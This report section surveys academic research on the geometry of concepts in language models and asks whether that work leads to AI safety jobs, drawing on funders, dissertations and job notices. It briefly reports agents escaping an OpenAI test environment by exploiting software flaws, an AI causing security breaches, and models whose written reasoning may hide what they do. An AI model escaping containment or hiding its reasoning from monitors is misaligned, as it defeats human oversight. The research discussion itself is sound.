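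| University of California, Berkeley; EPFL in Lausanne; Johns Hopkins University | Dhruva Karkada; Daniel Korchinski; Andres Nava, Matthieu Wyart | Fourier analysis, eigenvalues | Karkada and colleagues on word counts |
| Cornell University | Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg, Kenny Peng | Compressed sensing, extremal combinatorics | Garg and colleagues on capacity |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | Yuhao Li, Shengchao Liu | Group actions | Yao and colleagues on changes of coordinates |
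| University of Toronto, Department of Mathematics | Yevgeny Liokumovich | Geometry of the sphere, regression | Berdnikov and Liokumovich on star positions |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Computer Science | Marc Canby and coauthors | Definitions and tests of linearity | Lee and colleagues' survey |
| Technical University of Darmstadt, Computer Science | Federico Tiblias, Irina Bigoulaeva | Multidimensional scaling | Tiblias and colleagues on rival shapes |

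A single group can span several departments. Park and colleagues' slides for a 2024 workshop list Park under Statistics, Yo Joong Choe under the Data Science Institute, Veitch under both and Yibo Jiang under Computer Science. British universities usually put statistics inside the mathematics department, so the three British rows are weaker evidence of work by mathematicians than they seem. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley work mainly in statistics.

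### Few pure geometers

Groups in pure geometry or topology are rare. The clearest exception in the table is Liokumovich, whose earlier work concerns minimal surfaces, which model soap films. But the study of star positions relied on principal components and linear regression, and needed no theorem from differential geometry.

Topology has a small presence outside mathematics departments. In May 2025 the University of Amsterdam held a two-day workshop on geometrical and statistical methods for interpreting language models. The organisers expected about 40 participants and gave the first day a physics-oriented programme. In one talk, a researcher from Area Science Park in Trieste described a method for tracking which holes in a cloud of activations persist from layer to layer.

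Few geometers work in this area, probably because the shapes found so far, such as circles, intervals, spheres and trees, are easy to describe. It is harder to separate these shapes from everything else an activation encodes and to test whether the model uses them, which mostly takes statistics and experiments.

Physicists and engineers tend to look for a symmetry and derive the shape from it. Miolane, who directs the Geometric Intelligence Lab at Santa Barbara, argues for this approach on safety grounds in *Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines* (The Transmitter, 2026). The essay starts from an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment. Miolane accepts that closer surveillance and stricter isolation are sensible, but objects that they only prepare people to react. Engineers can calculate in advance what load a bridge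 can bear, and Miolane wants scientific laws that would allow similar predictions about AI. The results in the previous section fall well short of that, since they predict where months, chords and stars lie in activation space but not what an agent will do.

### A dissertation in statistics

In June 2026 the University of Chicago published Kiho Park's doctoral dissertation, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, which the university's record lists under the Department of Statistics. It consists of three studies, on concepts with two values, on hierarchies and on dual steering. Each also appeared at ICML or ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. Two of the studies appeared first at workshops, the smaller meetings attached to such conferences, including one at NeurIPS, another large conference.

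| Study | First public version | Workshop | Conference | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues on two-valued concepts | November 2023 | Causal Representation Learning, NeurIPS 2023 | ICML 2024, Vienna | Llama 2 7B, Gemma-2B |
| Park and colleagues on hierarchies | June 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | ICLR 2025, Singapore | Gemma-2B, LLaMA-3-8B |
| Park and colleagues on dual steering | February 2026 | None listed | ICML 2026, Seoul | Gemma-3-4B |

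Park came to the subject from conventional statistics. Park's personal page describes a degree in statistics and mathematics from Seoul National University and a paper on clustering data that lie on a torus. The journal *Annals of Applied Statistics* accepted that paper in March 2021, six months before Park started the doctorate. By contrast, ML Anthology's bibliography page *Park, Kiho* lists five items up to 2025, all from conferences or their workshops, and they represent only two distinct pieces of research.

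The dissertation suggests what a statistics department may accept in this area. Most of the theorems follow from the softmax rule by fairly short arguments in linear algebra or convex analysis, so much of the contribution is choosing definitions under which they hold. None of the three papers proves how quickly an estimate improves with more data, a standard kind of result in theoretical statistics. The papers do raise ordinary estimation problems, such as finding a concept's direction from fewer words than the space has dimensions.

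This is only one case, though, and Park's adviser, Veitch, works on the same questions. A department where nobody does might judge the same three papers differently. Reviewers in machine learning valued the work early on. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the critique of the hierarchy results discussed earlier, mentions that the study it criticises won first prize at the 2024 workshop.

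### Who pays for it

In the paper on dual steering, Park and colleagues acknowledge funding from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research and from Open Philanthropy. The Navy grant's number, N00014-23-1-2591, indicates that it was awarded in 2023, the year of the first paper, so this support goes back to the early work.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, it has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. A military research agency and a philanthropic funder of AI safety both supported the same mathematics. In physics, the Simons Foundation funds a collaboration on learning and neural computation.

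Academics with safety funding can do this work as mathematics or statistics, and their papers need not be mainly about safety. The abstract of Park's dissertation mentions interpretability and controlled steering, but not safety. The paper on dual steering mentions "trustworthy and controllable" systems in its first sentence but is otherwise about geometry. Modell and colleagues list safety and alignment among the implications of interpretability, then turn to metric spaces.

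### What an academic can gain

Much of a statistician's training applies directly. Modell used restricted maximum likelihood, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Bartlett, to decide how smooth the curves of the Manifold Probe should be. The rotation that separated the decades and the American states is Varimax, which Kaiser introduced in 1958 for factor analysis. Modell also proved a new result about fitting the probe by alternating between two ridge regressions, one for the function of the concept and one for the weights on the activations. Under mild conditions, this procedure converges to the best overall solution.

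Newer statistics are useful too. In the theory of Modell and colleagues, the cosine between nearby points on a curve falls as their concept values move apart, but the theory does not specify exactly how. An ordinary correlation coefficient would test this poorly because it measures how close a relation is to a straight line. Modell and colleagues therefore used Chatterjee's coefficient, which in large samples approaches 0 if two quantities are independent and 1 if the first determines the second, whatever the form of the relation.

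Language models also let researchers interested in latent variables test what they infer, such as a direction for gender or a curve for dates, by steering. Few applications of factor analysis allow such tests. A psychologist, for example, can't directly change a hidden trait inferred from a questionnaire. Steering tests can still mislead, as earlier sections explained.

Other questions need hardly any computing. The upper and lower bounds that Garg and colleagues proved on the number of dimensions differ by roughly a factor of log k, where k is the number of active features. Narrowing that gap is a combinatorics problem that can be worked on without running a language model.

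Nava and Wyart's proof in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* also uses standard mathematics. They write functions on a tree as sums of Haar wavelets, patterns that are positive on one side of a branching point and negative on the other. This splits the matrix of word scores into one block for each branching point. The block for a small subtree is a corner of the block for a larger one, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem the largest eigenvalue of a corner can't exceed that of the whole block. This gives the coarse-to-fine order described in the previous section.

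Information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces, is decades older than language models but is now used to study them. Park and colleagues say their work is the first to study how information geometry interacts with the linear representation hypothesis. They use two kinds of straight line between predictions, which the field already called e-geodesics and m-geodesics.

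Some results should remain useful even if interest in language models fades. Modell and colleagues point out that most of their theory also applies to text embeddings, the vectors that companies sell for search, recommendation and classification. Users of these services routinely treat cosine similarity as a measure of meaning, usually without a theory to justify it.

### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is that recent work on concept geometry goes to machine-learning conferences, which mathematicians and statisticians on a hiring committee may not know how to weigh against journals. Conference papers are also short, so the mathematics often goes in an appendix. Park and colleagues put every proof of their first paper there. But conferences publish faster. That paper was in print eight months after its first public version, while mathematics and statistics journals often take a year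 or more.

Departments differ in what they expect of applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Job Opening* advertises a postdoctoral position shared between statistics and electrical engineering. It requires publications in leading conferences and names NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the places to submit new work. Brown University asks applicants for its three-year Tamarkin positions in mathematics to name a professor there with similar interests, and wants their field to fit the department's current research. Mathematics departments normally ask for this, but it is hard to satisfy in a field with so few mathematicians.

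Experiments also date quickly, because a finding such as the separation of decades in Llama 2 has to be checked again in each new model, while a theorem about the softmax holds for any model that ends in one. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and Park and colleagues tested its 7-billion-parameter version that year. Modell was still using that version in May 2026, with lists of places and works that other researchers had compiled for a 2024 study. The language models in Park's three studies did not grow over time either. The largest had 7 billion parameters in the first study, 8 billion in the second and 4 billion in the third.

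Academics cannot simply switch to the strongest models, because companies with closed models do not provide the word vectors that the causal inner product requires or the activations that probing and steering require. Modell and colleagues could study OpenAI's embedding model only through the vectors it returns. They used GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to get activations from inside a language model. Contact with a company does not necessarily solve the problem. Karkada did part of the work on word counts during an internship at Google DeepMind, but the language model in Karkada and colleagues' main comparison was Gemma 2 2B, which anyone can download.

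The methods may also turn out not to be very useful, which is a risk for academics who enter the field for practical reasons. Park and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on linear representations are often brittle and have usually not matched fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour through further training. They take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete, but it could also mean that even a good account of the geometry is not the best way to control a model.

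### Positions and programmes in 2026

Several institutions advertised positions combining mathematics with AI safety in 2026, although none of the advertisements mentions the geometry of concepts. The closest match at a mathematical institution is at the Fields Institute in Toronto, whose *Centre for Mathematical AI* offers two-year fellowships in "Mathematics for AI Safety" jointly with Principles of Intelligence, a group that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The fellowships, which depend on funding, pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year and are open to people with doctorates in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities*, the announcement from Principles of Intelligence, gave a deadline of 31 January 2026, but the institute says it will keep the call open until it has filled every place.

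The fellowships are meant to develop rigorous foundations for interpretability, but the geometry in their description is that of the "learning landscape", the surface formed by a network's error as its parameters vary. This surface lies in a different space from the activations. The institute encourages applicants to interpret the topics broadly, so a proposal on concept geometry would probably be eligible. It also held a lecture series under the same title in autumn 2026. Fields Institute's *Lecture 05* lists Liokumovich as the speaker on 28 September.

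Brown's mathematics department opened a postdoctoral position on mathematics and AI in March 2026, with a deadline two weeks after the announcement reached AI safety researchers. The announcement, *Brown math department postdoctoral position*, came from a friend and former coauthor of Eric Larson, a professor there, who hoped that academics concerned with safety would apply. The department required a doctorate in mathematics and accepted any research involving both mathematics and AI. A safety researcher could have held the position, but it was not specifically for safety research. For the following year, Brown lists only the Tamarkin positions.

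Outside mathematics departments, the connection to safety is more explicit. The position at the University of Pennsylvania is about aligning language models and image generators, with provable guarantees that they satisfy constraints such as safety. It began on 1 July 2026 and lasts a year, but may be renewed. The subject is closer to constrained optimisation than to geometry. *Research Fellow* (I-Chun, 2026) advertised a fellowship in deep learning theory and AI safety with Andrew Saxe, whose laboratory spans two neuroscience institutes in London. The fellowship's research uses applied mathematics and statistical physics to study how a network's depth affects the representations it learns. Of these positions, it is the closest to the questions in the previous section.

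A larger programme at the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models, Hemmadi reports. The institute's scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. Coefficient Giving has provided an initial 10 million US dollars. The programme might ease the problem of access, but its stated aim is to quantify the risks of AI, and that work may or may not involve concept geometry.

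All of these positions and programmes are temporary. Permanent jobs are more likely to be advertised as data science. In the hiring round that began in October 2025, the University of Chicago's *Assistant Professor / Associate Professor, Data Science* invited applications for positions in statistics, computer science or both. The starting salary for assistant professors was 135,000 to 165,000 dollars. The dozen or so topics of interest included "safe and trustworthy AI", language models and high-dimensional statistical inference, and a researcher in concept geometry could apply under any of these three.

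## Whether this research leads to jobs in AI safety

A safety-oriented job is one on a team whose stated purpose is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Interpretability teams count if they study models for this reason. Jobs training or selling models do not count, even if the people who hold them care about safety. University posts need their own category, because academics largely choose what they work on, and some choose their topics for safety reasons.

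A safety team may employ several people who have published on the geometry of concepts without having hired them for that work or wanting more people like them. It could have hired them all for their programming.

### Where the authors went

Some researchers in this area work at companies with safety teams. Anthropic published the line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues, and Neel Nanda, who led one of the Othello studies, works at Google DeepMind. But a paper that people wrote as employees cannot be the reason the company hired them. Researchers who first published from a university are a better guide to whether this work leads to jobs. Seven people wrote the Chicago papers about concept directions, hierarchies and the origins of linear representations. Two of them, Pradeep Ravikumar and Bryon Aragam, listed university addresses on the paper about origins. Web pages give more detail about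 the careers of the other five.

Two of the five are academics. Yo Joong Choe held a postdoctoral fellowship at Chicago's Data Science Institute from 2023 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor at INSEAD, a business school, according to its page *Yo Joong (YJ) Choe*. Choe's recent interests include evaluating forecasts and measuring uncertainty through betting games. Victor Veitch is an assistant professor at Chicago and a research scientist at Google, according to the University of Chicago's *Victor Veitch*, which does not name the Google team. In another profile, *Victor Veitch*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Veitch calls it plausible that strong AI will arrive soon and change the rest of human history. Veitch adds that safety work leads to problems of fundamental importance for understanding machine learning, so an academic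 can evidently do this research for the same reasons as someone on a safety team.

Two others went into industry, but not to safety teams. Yibo Jiang, joint first author of the paper on the origins of linear representations, is a quantitative researcher at the trading firm Jump Trading. Jiang's personal page still lists the aim of using insights about representations "for alignment purposes". Jiang also coauthored the hierarchy paper, which was among the 1.8% chosen for a talk at ICLR. Goutham Rajendran, the other joint first author, joined the team at Meta that builds the Llama models. Rajendran describes the job as large-scale training, with a focus on reasoning and on models that handle more than text. Rajendran's page is undated, so Rajendran may have moved since.

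It is unclear what Kiho Park did after the dissertation. The University of Chicago's *Dissertation Defense Presentation* dates the defence to 23 April 2026, and the dissertation appeared in June, but Park's personal page still lists Park as a third-year student.

These five include two academics, two people in other parts of industry and one whose outcome is unknown. None is known to have joined a safety team, although Veitch's position at Google could be on one. Five cases are too few to give a rate, and only three are informative, because Veitch already had a faculty post and Park's outcome is missing. Even if half of all such authors joined safety teams, the chance that none of three did would be ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The three cases are also not independent, because all three people wrote papers with Veitch. It is not known whether any of them applied for a safety job.

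Widening the search would introduce other biases. Searching university papers would find people who liked academic work enough to publish it, but would tend to miss those who left for a company and stopped publishing. Searching company papers would find only people who already have company jobs. The table in the previous section doesn't solve this, because its addresses show where people such as Modell and Karkada worked when a paper came out, not where they went afterwards.

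### What employers ask for

Job notices are better evidence of what safety teams want, though they don't show whom the teams hired. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertise several roles on Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team, which aims to reduce existential risks from AI. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and Goodfire's *Research Scientist* advertise jobs studying the internals of large models. Simplex's *Research Scientist* (2026) comes from a small team at the Astera Institute, a research organisation with an endowment of over $3 billion.

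The other three employers are smaller or newer to the subject. Timaeus applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to AI alignment. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, advertised for a *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research*. Principles of Intelligence, which runs the fellowships at the Fields Institute, wanted engineers and scientists for its own interpretability research.

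| Employer | Mathematics | Coding | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None stated | Researchers must be fairly skilled engineers | No specific requirement |
| Anthropic | None stated; a strong research record in any field | Python; everyone on the team writes code | Everyone designs and runs them |
| Goodfire | A doctorate or equivalent experience in machine learning, computer science or a quantitative science | Fluency in Python and tools such as PyTorch | Prototyping ways to display and change a model's internal structures |
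| Simplex | Rigorous mathematics; depth in at least one quantitative field | Writing code as well as theory | Hands-on work with real models and data |
| Timaeus (scientist) | A strong mathematical background and research experience | PyTorch or similar | Running them on models with up to tens of billions of parameters |
| LawZero | A doctorate, with mathematics and statistics among the accepted fields; proofs of safety guarantees | None stated | Helping with tests as the system matures |
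| Principles of Intelligence | None stated for researchers | None stated | None stated |

Only Simplex, Timaeus and LawZero explicitly ask for mathematics, and none of the seven asks for differential geometry or topology. Coding is a more common requirement. Farquhar and Shah care mostly about how productive candidates are with strong coding agents, AI programs that write and run code. They allow these agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. This may help a mathematician who thinks clearly about experiments but programs slowly, though it also helps the other applicants.

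Anthropic's requirements come closest to supporting the claim that work on concept geometry can help someone get hired. Applicants need a strong research record in any field and "some work on Interpretability". A statistician with a paper on how Llama represents dates would presumably meet both requirements, but a paper on attention heads or neurons would satisfy the interpretability requirement equally well. Anthropic also regards AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with computer science, and warns applicants that the experiments are messy.

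A mathematician at LawZero could probably do most of the job with pen and paper. The work is to prove that a new kind of AI system has probabilistic safety guarantees when data and computing power are limited, which is similar to proving error bounds for finite samples in statistics. LawZero also wants applicants with a record of turning subtle intuitions into formal definitions and analysing them, as Park and colleagues' papers do. The subject is different from the geometry of concepts, though, and applicants must know the mathematics behind probabilistic machine learning.

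Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, is the most natural match for an algebraic geometer. The theory deals with models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Suppose a tiny network computes f(x) = abx with parameters a and b. Every pair with ab = 1 gives the same function, and the pairs that give zero form two lines that cross at the origin. Standard statistical approximations treat the error near the best parameters as a smooth bowl. That approximation fails at the crossing, so the theory uses algebraic geometry to analyse such points. This is the geometry of the parameters, not the activations. Applicants do not need deep knowledge of the theory, but Timaeus's scientists spend much of their time running experiments and logging the results in detail.

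Principles of Intelligence listed no skills for its research jobs. Some were temporary jobs helping to finish NeurIPS papers on subjects such as sparse autoencoders and networks that are interpretable by design. These could lead to permanent jobs for people who did well. It mentioned mathematics only for the job of a manager who would supervise fellows.

Pay and job security vary widely. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $560,000 a year and Goodfire $200,000 to $400,000, both well above the starting salary for Chicago's assistant professors. Timaeus paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour, including about 30% to make up for the lack of benefits, and tied the work to grants lasting six months to a year. The application deadlines for Timaeus and Principles of Intelligence passed in January and March 2026. The notices from Anthropic, Goodfire and LawZero are undated, so some of these jobs may no longer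 be open.

### A job about the geometry of beliefs

Of the seven employers, Simplex advertises the research closest to the geometry of concepts. Its founding result is that activations in transformers trained to predict the next symbol form shapes that researchers can calculate in advance using Bayes's rule.

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins. One is fair, the other lands heads 90% of the time, and after each toss there is a 20% chance that the person switches coins. An observer who starts out thinking the coins equally likely and sees heads should think it 64% likely that the biased coin was used (0.45 divided by 0.70). Allowing for a switch, the chance that the next toss will use the biased coin is 59%. After tails, it would be 30%. The observer's belief is a probability between 0 and 1, so it is a point on a line segment, and each toss moves it. With three coins, the belief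 is a point in a triangle, and the points reached by all possible sequences of tosses can form a fractal. Simplex found such fractals in the residual streams of transformers trained on simple sequences of this kind.

More recently, Simplex found that transformers split what they track into separate parts, which takes far fewer dimensions. For ten independent hidden variables with three values each, a joint belief assigns a probability to each of 3¹⁰ combinations and needs 59,048 dimensions. Ten separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or 20 in all. This works only as long as the variables remain independent given the network's input so far.

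The work clearly connects to the simplices and curves in earlier sections, and Simplex wants to extend it from artificial sequences to real language models. Simplex also has a team that looks for cases where the theory fails. Its hiring is the best evidence that a safety group will pay someone to study the geometry of activations. Still, the ideal candidate moves easily between theory and experiment, and the fields Simplex lists are dynamical systems, probability, deep learning, physics, information theory and neuroscience. Extensive experience in machine learning and some experience in interpretability are an advantage.

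### How many people do this work

*Representation structure and geometry*, an undated entry in an online review of AI safety research that was available by February 2026, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on the subject full time, but does not explain how the estimate was made. The entry lists 13 papers by 44 different people. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers of Simplex co-wrote four of the papers. Many of the 44 must also work on other things, so the upper end of the range would require many people who are not listed.

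The estimate is also based on a different definition of the subject. None of the 13 papers is by Park, Modell or Karkada, and the entry treats "concept-based interpretability" as a separate, related area. Some of the papers are about quite different kinds of geometry, such as how a network's structure develops during training.

The job market is small, whatever the exact number. If the field grew by half in one year, it would gain 5 to 25 full-time positions worldwide, and doctoral students would fill some of them. People who want a safety job would be unwise to prepare only for work on concept geometry. Most of the employers above want interpretability researchers in general, and this estimate excludes their teams.

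### Whether safety needs a theory of this kind

Future demand depends partly on whether employers conclude that AI safety needs a mathematical theory. Miolane thinks it does. The Geometric Intelligence Lab, which Miolane directs, starts from the hypothesis that AI is hard to control and trust because the appropriate mathematics is missing. On The Long Now Podcast (2026), Miolane described the goal as a mathematical theory of intelligence, with equations that cover both AI and brains. In the December 2026 essay for The Transmitter, Miolane also expects the laws that predict AI's behaviour to apply to brains.

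Some employers share much of this view. Simplex holds that "understanding is safety", and Anthropic's interpretability team thinks that understanding a model's mechanisms is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. The line-break study is a small example of what Miolane hopes for, since Gurnee and colleagues' understanding of the attention heads led them to the string "@@", which disrupts the model's predictions.

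Miolane's comparison with bridges, from the same essay, is less convincing for AI agents. An engineer can calculate what a bridge will bear because the likely loads are known and steel behaves the same way in every bridge. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did so by finding flaws in the software around them. With a perfect theory of the agents' activations, researchers might have learned that they were looking for a way out, but not whether one existed. It is also uncertain how far results about one model apply to the next. The lab at Santa Barbara hopes to use the same mathematics to build networks that perform better without more data or computing power, so a successful theory would benefit more than safety.

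Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 for a more practical standard, under which researchers prefer simple methods and judge a new one by whether it beats them on a useful task. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests, and a linear probe catches 95% of them. A method based on curved manifolds would have to catch more or cost less to be worth using, however accurately it described the activations. Several methods in earlier sections do poorly by this standard. Partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones, and whitening with a fake covariance matrix helped carry concepts between languages as much as whitening with the real one.

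This standard works only when someone knows the right answers. Researchers can compare two detectors of harmful requests because they can label the requests, but nobody has a reliable set of examples of an advanced model secretly planning to deceive its developers. Theory might be most useful in cases like the second, where its failures would also be hardest to notice.

As of July 2026, Farquhar and Shah of Google DeepMind's safety team expect the team to spend more of its effort on putting research into practice. But they also choose projects largely by conceptual arguments about future systems, because they expect much of the work on current systems not to carry over. They admit that this approach has made them late to some useful work on current models. The approach favours theorems that hold for every model, though a theorem is useful for safety only if it bears on something dangerous.

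Farquhar and Shah describe their plans for interpretability in a single phrase. Their team has mostly studied how to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and thinks it has done much of the easy work. It is now preparing for models whose written reasoning no longer reveals what they are doing. One of four possible approaches is to extend interpretability to "latent architectures", in which the model reasons in its activations instead of in words. Researchers would then have to read those activations, which could make the methods in earlier sections more valuable. However, Farquhar and Shah do not mention geometry, and the other three approaches don't depend on it.

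The two positions are closer than they look, because a predictive theory can also be compared with a baseline. The obvious baseline is to run the model on many inputs and observe its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 strings in the line-break example, and someone who knew nothing about attention heads could have found "@@" by the same search. Understanding the model therefore saved little effort. It would save much more with a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a billion conversations. Correctly predicting such a behaviour would be a convincing case for geometry, but no study in the previous sections does this.

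### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Companies are already willing to consider paying a great deal for interpretability. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. Goodfire had raised over $200 million by then, according to a recent version of its job notice for research scientists. An older version gave the total as $57 million.

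OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, also names Goodfire, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as one of four outside groups that will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, their safeguards and the systems that monitor them. Assessors have to disclose conflicts of interest, which matters if one of them has discussed being bought by OpenAI.

All this is evidence of demand for interpretability, but much weaker evidence of demand for research on the geometry of concepts. A company that considers a purchase may also decide against it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers believe. If Cammarata is right, companies may have less need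 for methods that search for directions and curves across thousands of dimensions. But Goodfire's researchers ran some of the main experiments on steering along curves, so a larger Goodfire might well hire more people for such work.

### What a geometer or statistician would need to add

For most of these jobs, mathematicians would need to show that they can work with real models. Anthropic and Goodfire require Python, and Goodfire and Timaeus name PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks. Simplex wants people who are as comfortable at a terminal as at a whiteboard. Timaeus gives applicants a paid four-hour task that resembles the job, so having proved theorems would not be enough there.

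Anthropic also requires some experience of interpretability, while Goodfire and Simplex treat it as an advantage. Golechha and Nandi's test of the hierarchy results on nonsense categories is a good model for a first project. It required programming, a control experiment and an understanding of the theory, but no access to a company's private models. Anthropic also looks for people who enjoy writing up their results even when they find no effect.

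A statistician probably has less to learn than a geometer. Designing controls, estimating a curve from noisy data and deciding whether two shapes fit the data equally well are ordinary statistical tasks, and many experiments in the earlier sections needed better baselines. A geometer who has only written proofs would have to learn these skills as well as programming. LawZero is the exception in listing no coding requirement, but a geometer would still have to learn the theory of probabilistic machine learning to work there.

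A fellowship isn't always easier to get than a job. Goodfire's research fellowship required previous machine learning research and proficiency in Python. Principles of Intelligence advertised a more gradual route, the Iliad Intensive, which is a taught introduction to technical AI alignment in London. The separate Iliad Fellowship offers three months of mentored research.

Applicants from mathematics also have to explain why they want to work on safety. Google DeepMind's team looks for people who accept that AGI might come soon and could pose an existential risk, which Farquhar and Shah say is hard to judge from a CV. They ask for one paragraph on why the applicant would be a good fit and another on why they want the job, in simple and blunt language. They advise applicants who have never had a job related to extreme risks from AI to explain why they want to change direction.
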